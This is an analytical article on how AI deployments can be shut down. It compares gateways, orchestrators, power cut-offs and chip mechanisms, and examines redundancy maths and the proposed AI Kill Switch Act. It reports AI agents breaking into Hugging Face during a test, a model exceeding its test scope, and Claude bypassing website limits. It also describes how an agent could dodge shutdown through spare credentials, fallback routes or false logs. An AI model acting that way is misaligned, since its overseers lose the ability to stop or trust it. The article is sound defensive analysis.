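| Suspend one account | One customer | 64 |
| Throttle one account | One customer, whose work slows down | 64 |
| Filter one kind of request | People who send it, and some who send harmless requests like it | 64 |
| Send all requests to an earlier version | Everyone, if its answers are worse | 32, if the earlier version takes over site B's servers |
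| Block the model | Every outside user | 64 |

Only the fallback to an earlier version ends any instances, and it does so only to free servers for that version. In the last row, the instances stay loaded, so the company can restore service in seconds by lifting the block. To end them, an operator has to send the orchestrator a separate order after the block.

Throttling an account lowers the rate at which it may send requests. An agent that needs 600 more answers from the model finishes in half an hour at 20 a minute. At two a minute it needs five hours, which gives staff time to read its logs and call the customer. Throttling suits an operator who is suspicious but unsure, though it does little if the next few requests are the harmful ones.

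An API key doesn't always correspond to one user, because some customers resell access. GitHub offers Fable 5 to programmers at many companies through Copilot, its coding assistant. It leaves the model off by default for business customers, and each customer's administrator has to switch it on (GitHub, 2026). The administrator, GitHub and Anthropic can therefore each cut off the same programmer. GitHub and the administrator are better placed to cut off only that programmer, since revoking a reseller's only key would also cut off the reseller's other users.

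### Tasks already in progress

A gateway checks each request when it arrives, so a block may not stop an answer the model has already started unless the gateway also closes the connection. An agent's task consists of many requests, so the effect of a block on the task depends largely on where the harness runs.

If the harness runs on the customer's own machine, the gateway blocks its next request, but commands the agent has already started keep running. The harness may also send the same conversation to a different model and continue.

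Some companies run both the model and the harness for their customers. The customer submits a task once, and later steps may go from the harness to the model instance without passing through the public gateway. Suspending the account could then keep the customer from watching the task without stopping the agent, unless the company has linked account status to running jobs.

When Anthropic blocked two models in June 2026, running sessions began to fail and new requests fell back to another model, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). Fallback helps customers with deadlines, but if the task is harmful, the replacement model may finish it. An operator who wants to end a task should therefore block the API key or account behind it from using any model, rather than block a single model.

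### The June 2026 access block

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers.

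Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A gateway can distinguish users only by information it has, such as keys, accounts, payment details and network addresses. Filtering by network address would have cut off an American in Toronto and let in a Canadian in Boston. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now need controls that check users' nationality.

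| Date and Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 12 June, 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
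| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

The evening times come from copies of the companies' notices in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Based on these times, the public announcement came about three and a half hours after the order, though the block itself may have come sooner. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that the government had allowed 90 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

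The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Officials were reportedly also concerned about unauthorised Chinese access (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic complied but objected to recalling a widely used product over a narrow bypass. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities.

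Anthropic then worked with the government on a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The dispute began with a block on two whole models and ended with this filter on one kind of request. The filter might have been enough to address the safeguard problem on 12 June, but it could not have shown who was using the models.

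Until then, American export controls had mostly covered things that people ship or send. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat remote access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

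Officials were worried about what people might do with the models. The episode is good evidence of how quickly a company can shut out its users, but it provides almost none about stopping a system acting on its own.

### Copies beyond the public gateway

Anthropic also sells its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It could not cut off Amazon's customers by changing its own gateway, so it asked Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions. Each additional host adds another company that has to carry out the shutdown. Restoring access also depended on the hosts. On 30 June Anthropic could give a date for its own products, but for the three clouds it promised only to restore access as quickly as possible.

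Internal use is a larger gap. Employees and internal agents often reach instances over the company's network, where there is no customer account to suspend. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal evaluation, so blocking every customer would not have stopped them. The Commerce Department closed part of this gap by naming Anthropic's foreign employees in its order, but it did not forbid American employees to use the models.

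Developers also license models to customers who run them on their own servers, behind their own gateways. The developer then needs the customer's cooperation to stop the model, unless it kept control of a decryption key. If the weights are openly available for download, the developer has no specific party to ask for cooperation.

### Businesses that depend on the model

GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot on the day of the order and kept Anthropic's other models available. The June suspension was a fairly mild test for businesses that depended on the model, because it was three days old and most of them could go back to whatever they had used the week before. Losing a model that a business had relied on for a year, or every model from one company at once, would do far more damage.

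Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, called the shutdown a warning to companies that use AI to serve their customers. Info-Tech Research Group wrote that buyers, who used to ask mainly whether a model could do the work, now wanted to know whether they could rely on access and who could take it away. As Congress considers bills that would require AI companies to be able to cut off users, McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, urges organisations to plan for a shutdown.

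The usual precaution against losing access to a model is to have a second one ready. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 had errors for four and a half hours on 16 July, Copilot users could avoid them by choosing another model or letting Copilot choose. A second model from the same company is enough for such a fault, but a shutdown of all the company's models requires one from another company. Businesses should test the substitute on their real tasks beforehand, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. Long tasks should save their progress, and a hospital or a bank also needs staff who can do the urgent work by hand.

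A substitute model may also have different data retention terms. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that its classifiers can detect misuse, while the other Claude models in Copilot have zero data retention. A business that has promised its clients that nobody stores their data can therefore switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in an emergency, but not the other way around.

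Automatic switching also works against a shutdown, because software that moves a task to another model whenever one refuses it will move harmful tasks as well as useful ones. A well-designed harness retries or switches when the gateway is overloaded, but stops and alerts a person when the gateway has suspended the harness's account. This requires the gateway to return different errors for the two cases.

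### Closing the outbound edge

Closing the outbound edge leaves the model available but restricts what its agents can do. Suppose the harness in the example runs at site A, and the company blocks the harness's connections to the internet. All 64 instances keep running and customers notice nothing. The agent can no longer send email, change the code repository or send commands to the computer it rented, although that computer continues to carry out the commands it already has. Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the operator also has to close the ones already open.

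Whoever runs the agent's tools controls the network edge. If a customer runs the harness on its own network, the developer can refuse the agent's API requests but can't restrict what the agent connects to.

Agents that do technical work usually need some network connections, so many operators allow a short list of destinations and block the rest. This restriction fails if an agent can use an allowed machine to reach blocked destinations. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet this way, through an internal package store.

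Until recently, testers often left this edge open on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test of its hacking skills, which was then AISI's standard practice but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

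Anthropic had similar trouble with its own tests. On 9 October, the company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies, and submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

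Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the evaluations will stay offline until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Customers kept their access, and tests that need no live website could continue. Tests of web browsing presumably have to use saved or simulated pages, which are less realistic. The suspension applies to evaluations, although some of the actions that led to it happened during internal use.

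A firewall that refuses one connection leaves the agent running and free to try something else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter control for its test environments, a classifier that watches for a model that aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. That seems a better response to an agent that tries to get around a refusal, though a false alarm also ends the whole task. The classifier also gives some protection against mistakes in the network's settings. When Anthropic reviewed its recent evaluations, it found several such mistakes that models had used, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems.

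### Refused calls and missing requests

When a gateway blocks every user, idle instances behind it cannot detect that requests have stopped, because a model computes only while working on a request. An agent can get more information if its harness passes on an error message or its tools fail to connect, but either may look like an ordinary fault, depending on the wording. An agent that could still browse the web on the evening of 12 June could have read Anthropic's announcement.

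Later models may know of a block only because someone tells them. Willison (2026) quotes instructions in which Anthropic tells a newer Claude model, Opus 5, about the June suspension, because the events happened after the model's training data ended.

Changing a route or restoring a key requires administrator credentials for the gateway, and an agent that maintains the company's network may have them. The filters are easier to influence because they judge text that the user and the model produce, and Anthropic accepts that people can sometimes trick them.

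An agent can keep operating through any route left open, such as another valid key, a fallback model, a copy in a different cloud or a direct connection inside the company. Before an emergency, an operator needs a list of these routes that names someone who can close each one. In June, the routes to Fable 5 included at least Anthropic itself, GitHub and three cloud companies.

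## Is the lowest point the safest, and do several points help?

An operator who presses the emergency power off (EPO) button at both sites stops all 64 instances at once, without needing a list of the routes to them. A low shutdown point is also attractive because an AI system should find it hard to interfere with a circuit breaker.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, make this case for chips. An agent is useful only if it has broad permissions, they point out, and it runs in the same software as the rules that restrain it. They therefore want limits on AI to take effect "below any layer that AI can reach". Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

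1. An AI system is software, and software can affect only what it can reach.
2. Less software can reach the lower layers of a computer system than the upper ones.
3. A lower shutdown point is therefore harder for an AI system to defeat.
4. The shutdown point that is hardest to defeat is the safest.

People seldom state the last step, and it is the weakest.

### What software can reach

The argument leaves out people. A system that can't touch a breaker can still write to the electrician. This weakens the argument only somewhat, because a guard whom the system tries to talk out of pressing a button may refuse and can report the attempt. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on RAND research into closing off a system's technical means of attack, so that it has to rely on methods such as persuasion, which have a real chance of failure or detection.

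Networked command paths are a bigger problem because they let a mechanism be reached from higher up, however low it sits. A chip licence acts far below the orchestrator, but its approvals pass through many ordinary computers on the way to the chip. A networked rack outlet is about as low as the emergency power-off (EPO), yet an administrator's password is enough to switch it back on.

Ma and Forzani's mechanism has no interface that software can see, but something still has to trigger it. They require the trigger to stay within the same trust domain, the set of components that the designers trust and protect together. A detector on the chip would need advances in interpreting a model's internal workings. An order from an outside authority would need a valid signature to prevent forgery, but they accept that the AI system might try to block the order. The number of computers and accounts between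 the person who decides and the part that interrupts the system is a better guide to safety than depth. By that count, a wired EPO button does very well and a chip licence rather badly.

### Copies and costs

A mechanism can be impossible to defeat and still leave the system running. Cutting the grid connection, the lowest point of all, leaves the generators supplying power, and opening any breaker at site A leaves the system running at site B. A shutdown by a cloud provider can fall short in the same way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that customers can move to a provider in a less regulated country, and that a provider cannot control machines on a customer's own premises. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that the parties have to coordinate when no single party can bring about an effective halt.

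Cost is the other weakness, because it affects how soon anyone gives the order. Suppose a prompt stop would prevent $2 million of damage if an alarm is real. At the average outage cost that Emerson reported, nearly $9,000 a minute, an hour without site A costs about $540,000, so stopping the site is worthwhile only if the alarm has at least a 27% chance of being real. If suspending one account costs $500, it is worthwhile at a chance of 1 in 4,000. A single odd log entry may justify the suspension, while staff might need an hour of investigation to justify the power cut. That hour adds to the total time needed to stop the system, even though the breaker itself opens in a fraction of a second.

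Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that there are incentives not to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown hurts operations and competitiveness. Gruetzemacher proposes making shutdowns less harmful, for instance by preparing food, medicine and power supplies for an interruption, so that officials will be more willing to order one.

Ma and Forzani propose a less drastic mechanism, which slows a chip by restricting its memory system. They regard shutting down the whole chip as suited to a threat that is "certain and severe". In simulations of an NVIDIA A100, an older accelerator, reducing a memory resource to an eighth cut performance by up to 80%, so an hour's work could take five hours. Performance settled at the new level within about 80,000 clock cycles, or 40 millionths of a second at 2 gigahertz. Some restrictions mainly slow the reading of a prompt and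 others the writing of an answer, which spares some of the chip's other work. Slowing an agent gives staff time to investigate, but it won't help much if the agent needs only a few more steps to do serious harm.

### The shutdown points compared

The table lists the shutdown points from lowest to highest. Speed is the time from the order to the stop, excluding the time people take to decide.

| Shutdown point | Speed | Smallest stop | What survives | Can the AI system perceive it? | Can it influence it? | Can it route around it? |
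|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Days, while generators have fuel | One building | Everything, at first | Yes, from power alerts | Through people or networked controls | Yes: generators, site B |
| EPO or UPS output | Under a second | One room | Stored weights | Hardly, if wired | Through people, if wired | Yes: site B, rack batteries |
| Chip off-switch (design only) | Days | One chip | Stored weights | With access to licence traffic | Through the authorizer or its keys | Yes: chips without it |
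| Firmware licence (proposal) | Days | One chip | Stored weights, perhaps spare licences | With access to licence traffic | Also through firmware flaws | Yes: chips without it |
| Management controller | Seconds | One server | Stored weights, the controller | Not if forced | With an administrator's password | Yes: any server the order misses |
| Key to the weights | At the next restart or end of lease | One model | Running instances, until then | With access to key-service logs | With key-service credentials | Yes: unencrypted copies |
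| Orchestrator | About 30 seconds | One job | Machines, weights, credentials | With access to cluster records | With permission to change jobs | Yes: other clusters |
| Stored weights | As instances restart | One model version | Running instances | With access to storage | With permission to restore files | Yes: any missed copy |
| Request to the model | Seconds, if it complies | One agent | All instances | Always | Completely | Yes: programs already started |
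| API gateway | Seconds | One key | All instances | From errors or news | With gateway credentials | Yes: other keys, internal access |
| Network edge | Seconds | One connection | All instances | From failed connections | With firewall credentials | Yes: connections left open |

The wired EPO has the best combination of speed and resistance to influence. But it is among the least precise, and it leaves the weights ready to load again. The orchestrator and the gateway are nearly as fast in practice and far more precise, but they depend on credentials that an agent might hold. Every shutdown point can be bypassed, usually by ordinary means such as a second site.

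The argument therefore supports only a much narrower claim, that the lowest point is a good last resort for hardware the operator controls, provided the command path is short.

### When switching off is enough

For a model on known hardware, simply switching it off is often an effective safeguard. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept this but identify three conditions that it takes for granted:

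- People identify the danger in time.
- The danger is confined to parts that people can get at.
- Stopping those parts does not create a greater hazard.

None of these conditions concerns how low the shutdown point is.

Suppose a criminal uses a stolen key to have the two-site deployment write fraudulent emails. Every request passes through the gateway, so revoking the key there contains the danger and inconveniences one customer. The only uncertainty is when the operator will discover the fraud, since a filter or a victim's complaint may take days to reveal it. Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident, which here is revoking the key. Pressing the EPO at site A would be far more disruptive and wouldn't work, because site B would keep answering.

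OpenAI's July incident was harder to stop. The company had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it did not run on the evaluations involved. Apart from what the agents had done on other companies' systems, the danger was largely confined to machines OpenAI controlled. Even so, staff took until 29 July to find and stop every workload.

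Stopping OpenAI's research runs was expensive but did not create a greater hazard. The company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one. Many workloads were still paused in mid-August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the company's products kept working.

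Cutting the cluster's power would have ended the agents' processes but left everything they had written to disk. OpenAI had to reinstall the compromised machines and rebuild the cluster. Gruetzemacher likewise separates containing a system from eliminating the threat, because people who lift the restrictions too early return to the situation they started with. OpenAI did roughly this in early July, when it resumed the evaluations after rebuilding the package store.

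Shutdown requires that people can reach the system, and they can't reach a copy on unknown hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centers. Otherwise, the authorities first have to find the machines. In the paper's more pessimistic scenario, many copies run on consumer computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Tools that detect AI-written text might help locate these copies.

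Measures such as shutting down networks or electricity over a wide area need no precise location, but they are likely to violate the condition about greater hazards. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power infrastructure could directly affect life-support equipment. Inactive copies of the system might also survive and start again afterwards.

Hidden copies are the case where a low shutdown point has a clear advantage, because Petrie's chip blocks would stop a copy without anyone having to find it. This advantage comes as much from the fail-closed design as from the low placement, and it remains theoretical until chips with the blocks exist.

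### Common-cause failure

Several shutdown points add protection only if each could stop the whole system by itself. If they cover different copies, all of them have to work. In June, at least five companies had to act to close the routes to Fable 5. If each of five companies had a 99% chance of doing its part, independently of the others, the chance that at least one route stayed open would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

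Suppose two stops each cover the entire deployment and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands.

Safety engineers distrust that figure because backups often fail for the same reason. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, define a common-cause failure as two or more components failing at once through a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which is whatever exposes them all to that cause. For example, a flood can stop two pumps in the same basement; the flood is the shared cause and the basement is the coupling mechanism. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 US reactor safety study. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, cites the Three Mile Island accident as an example of a common-cause failure,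 and its operating experience shows that common causes contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable.

The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, it assumes that when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails. Beta (β) is the share of each component's failures that come from that cause. With p as the failure rate of one stop, both fail together at a rate of

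βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If β is 10%, this is 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081, or about once in 925 demands. The shared cause accounts for more than 92% of that total.

| Arrangement | How often every stop fails |
|---|---|
| One stop | 1 in 100 |
| Two stops, 10% of failures shared | 1 in 925 |
| Three stops, 10% shared | 1 in 999 |
| Two stops, 5% shared | 1 in 1,700 |
| Two stops, 1% shared | 1 in 5,000 |
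| Two stops, nothing shared | 1 in 10,000 |

Adding a third stop with the same weakness reduces the risk by almost nothing, while halving the shared failures nearly halves it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar point about alignment techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten would fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in 10 if their failures always coincided. They would therefore often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different circumstances from the others.

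The same reasoning supports some low-tech shutdown points. Electricians who open breakers by hand might fail once in 20 attempts. If their failures were independent of the orchestrator's, both would fail together once in 2,000 demands, less than half as often as two software stops that share 10% of their failures.

### An adversary chooses what fails

These rates describe accidents, but an AI system that is trying to keep running could deliberately look for whatever its shutdown mechanisms have in common. If one administrator account controls both stops and the system has a one-in-five chance of obtaining it, both stops fail at least one time in five, however reliable each is in ordinary tests.

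Colgan and colleagues write that an adversarial system would try to make every attempt to stop it fail at once, so such a failure is "not a conjunction of bad luck." In their example, an agent spends several weeks giving false logs to the firm that runs it. The firm could have five excellent shutdown points and use none of them, because all five depend on somebody reading those logs.

Independence therefore has to cover everything from the trigger to the shutdown point. In the two-site deployment, the company might use the orchestrator as one stop and the management controllers as another. They run on different hardware, but the company may have given both the same login system, administrators and network. To separate them, it would need:

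- accounts for the management controllers that no agent holds and that the ordinary login system can't reset
- a management network that keeps working if someone takes over the main one
- a second person who can order a forced power-off and who gets the alarm through another channel
- tests of each stop with the other unavailable

The second person adds little protection if both people read an alert summary that the same AI model wrote.

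Some industrial plants made a comparable mistake. *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors* (2021) describes two good ideas that some plants combined without much analysis. One was to use three sensors for steadier control, and the other was to shut down only when two of three sensors agree, which avoids needless shutdowns. When the same sensors serve both purposes, bad readings can push the process into danger and also keep the shutdown system from detecting it.

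Software adds the risk that every copy has the same bug. Running the same shutdown program on two computers protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program. The NRC's current guidance for digital control systems covers latent design defects that several channels may share, and includes diversity as one of the defences.

Testing also needs to be independent. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A single test also goes out of date. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* observes that unrelated changes over days or weeks can together open a gap, and recommends using AI agents to test the protections continuously. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, verifying that emergency mechanisms can withstand human error and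 exploitation by AI is still a significant challenge.

### The price of false trips

Each additional way to stop a system can also stop it by mistake. Engineers call a shutdown without a real danger a false or spurious trip. An accidental press of the EPO button can cause one. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) treats the cost of such trips as a design factor alongside the required level of safety.

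The usual method of balancing the two is voting. Suppose the company has monitors that each miss one real danger in 100 and each raise a false alarm on one day in 100. If they err independently, the voting rule has these effects:

| Rule for stopping | Real dangers missed | Days with a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
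| Both of two | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |

A system that stops when either of two monitors raises an alarm misses very little, but Instrumentation Tools' *1oo2 Voting Architecture* notes that this arrangement doubles the false shutdowns. Here that means about seven a year, which may lead staff to look for ways to disable the mechanism. Requiring alarms from any two of three monitors gives up some protection but reduces false shutdowns to about one in nine years. Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* calls this the most complex and costly of these arrangements, though still very popular.

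For AI, the extra monitors could use a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, so three separate monitors of that size would use roughly 60%. Using the same model for all three might make them cheaper to build and maintain, but they would then probably miss the same things.

A shutdown mechanism can also cause harm through its own faults. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, used a killswitch to turn off some internal test rules. Staff had used the switch before and followed the standard procedure, but the company admitted it had never applied the switch to that type of rule (quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage*, 2025). Doing so exposed an old bug, and for about 25 minutes the network failed to serve traffic for 28% of the applications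 behind it, according to Cloudflare (2025).

The change had gone through a system that updates Cloudflare's whole network within seconds. The company then sped up work on stricter controls over how changes spread and on replacing fail-closed logic in critical components, Converge Digest reports. Both measures make sense for a business that has to keep websites online, but an operator can't simply copy them in a mechanism for stopping a hostile AI system. A gradual rollout could give the AI warning, and removing fail-closed logic could let it keep running when the signal disappears.

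A reasonable compromise is to require more evidence for stops that do more damage. One alarm could be enough to slow an account or suspend a single job, because staff can reverse either within minutes. Forcing off every server at a site could require alarms from two of three monitors, or an alarm from one monitor and a person's approval. The wired EPO would work without any of these, so someone in the building could still press it if the monitors failed.

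## Who can order a shutdown, and how fast

The person who presses the EPO button at site A may not work for the company whose model is running there. Many companies rent space in another firm's data center, and that firm owns the button. Others also rent the servers from a cloud provider.

Suppose the company in the two-site deployment licensed its model from a developer. It keeps its own servers in a leased room at site A and rents the 32 servers at site B from a cloud provider. The company controls the gateway and the orchestrator at both sites. It can force off the servers at site A through their management controllers, but the cloud provider controls the management controllers at site B. The landlord has the EPO button and the UPS breakers, and a utility can disconnect the building. The chip maker signs the accelerators' firmware but has no switch to turn them off. The developer has no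 technical means of stopping any instance unless it runs the service that releases the key to the weights.

Any of these owners could act within minutes if the right person answered the phone and agreed, but getting that agreement is the slow part. A landlord who cuts a tenant's power because a stranger asked risks a lawsuit, and may also stop other tenants' machines in the same room. People inside a single company can also disagree with the alarm, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June when they let the evaluation continue. Even when Anthropic complied with the US government's order that same month, it took hours to announce the block.

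### Six rungs, from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an escaped AI system as a ladder. In their table, the deployer is the company that puts a model to use, and a colocation operator rents out data center space to several companies.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
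| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, revoked credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
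| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The first three rungs depend on companies that build, run or host the model and can act without a court. From the fourth rung up, officials may have to compel someone who has no connection to the model and may not know it is dangerous. According to the paper, ordinary misuse and breakdowns are easier to handle because each has an owner whom the authorities can order to act.

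Cutting the grid supply becomes relevant only after the other shutdown methods have failed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways this could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act because the system is acting on its own. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

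A single deception could cause several of these failures. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm has licensed a model, adapted it for commercial cyber operations and put it in a colocation data center. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, but it produces false logs, so the firm sees no reason to stop it. The data center's operator sees no reason to step in either, because the firm pays on time. If officials ask for evidence, the firm will unknowingly give them the same false logs, and they may hesitate too. The developer might have been more suspicious, but it has no operational control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

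To avoid this, an authority needs at least one source of evidence that doesn't pass through the firm, such as the victims' records or the carrier's traffic data.

### What US officials can do now

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut the electricity to an AI system both quickly and lawfully. Officials would first have to find the hardware, then deal with backup power and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

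The paper considers a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. This is the right case to worry about, because it is serious enough for officials to want a shutdown but not so plainly catastrophic that everyone would cooperate. The paper deliberately leaves out threats to civilisation, where officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

The June order to Anthropic shows that federal officials can act much faster at the gateway. The Commerce Department could use existing export controls, and Anthropic could itself cut off the access in question. But export controls were not written for systems that escape control. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the order as an awkward use of an export law and offers the AI Kill Switch Act as a replacement.

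### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would give the main role to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to write rules requiring companies to maintain four capabilities. The House text doesn't specify shutdown points, but three of the four capabilities have an obvious place in the two-site deployment.

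| Required capability | Likely shutdown point | What could keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | Orchestrator | Copies on other companies' machines |
| Terminate user access | API gateway | All 64 instances, and agents inside the company |
| Suspend an account, user or pattern of use | API gateway | The service for everyone else |
| Shut down the technology | Not specified | Depends on the method |

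The bill doesn't define the last capability. A company could presumably satisfy it by setting the declared number of instances to zero, withholding the key to the weights, or forcing off its servers. These methods differ greatly in how long they keep the system off. The required rules could settle this.

In writing them, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated framework that matches the response to the severity and immediacy of the risk. Measures include slowing inference, reducing the system's computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA would publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days.

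The bill applies to companies that operate a covered AI system or a product containing one, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. TechTarget expects the revenue threshold to limit the bill mostly to major developers and system builders.

A large cloud company that resells another developer's model might also qualify, since it operates the model and charges for it. The landlord, the utility and the chip maker would not qualify. The mid-sized firm in the Brown University example wouldn't either, unless it earned far more than its description suggests. The developer in that example might well qualify, but an order to it would achieve little because it can't stop the agent.

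If "technology" in the revenue test means a particular model, a model released in June earned nothing in the previous calendar year, so its developer might fall outside the definition during the months when people know least about how the model behaves. The bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions by rule, and an update could fix this.

**When an order is possible.** After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could order a company to act if a "covered incident" has occurred. The definition includes:

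- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The second item is hard to meet, but the fourth is very easy to meet. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misunderstood its task has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The bill gives examples of loss of control, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but doesn't limit the term to them. The requirement that an order be proportionate to the incident is the main protection against a shutdown over something trivial.

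Lieu's office says the bill addresses the Hugging Face breach and the problem with Anthropic's models, but the text fits both events imperfectly. A covered incident has to occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. The exclusion probably stopped applying when they left the test environment, because the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but a company could dispute this during the incident. In the Anthropic case, officials acted on a risk before any reported disaster, whereas the bill's emergency power applies only after an incident has happened.

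After a shutdown order, the company would have to preserve the weights and telemetry, notify operators and users, and confirm to the Secretary that it has obeyed, all "as soon as practicable." The Secretary would then verify this through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review, and report to Congress. The bill sets no deadline in minutes or hours for the shutdown itself.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the company's request was decided.

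A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue. For one earning $20 billion a year, it is about nine hours' revenue, and a company that large might prefer to pay while it contested the order. The Secretary could impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The Attorney General could also sue in a district court, even before an expected violation took place.

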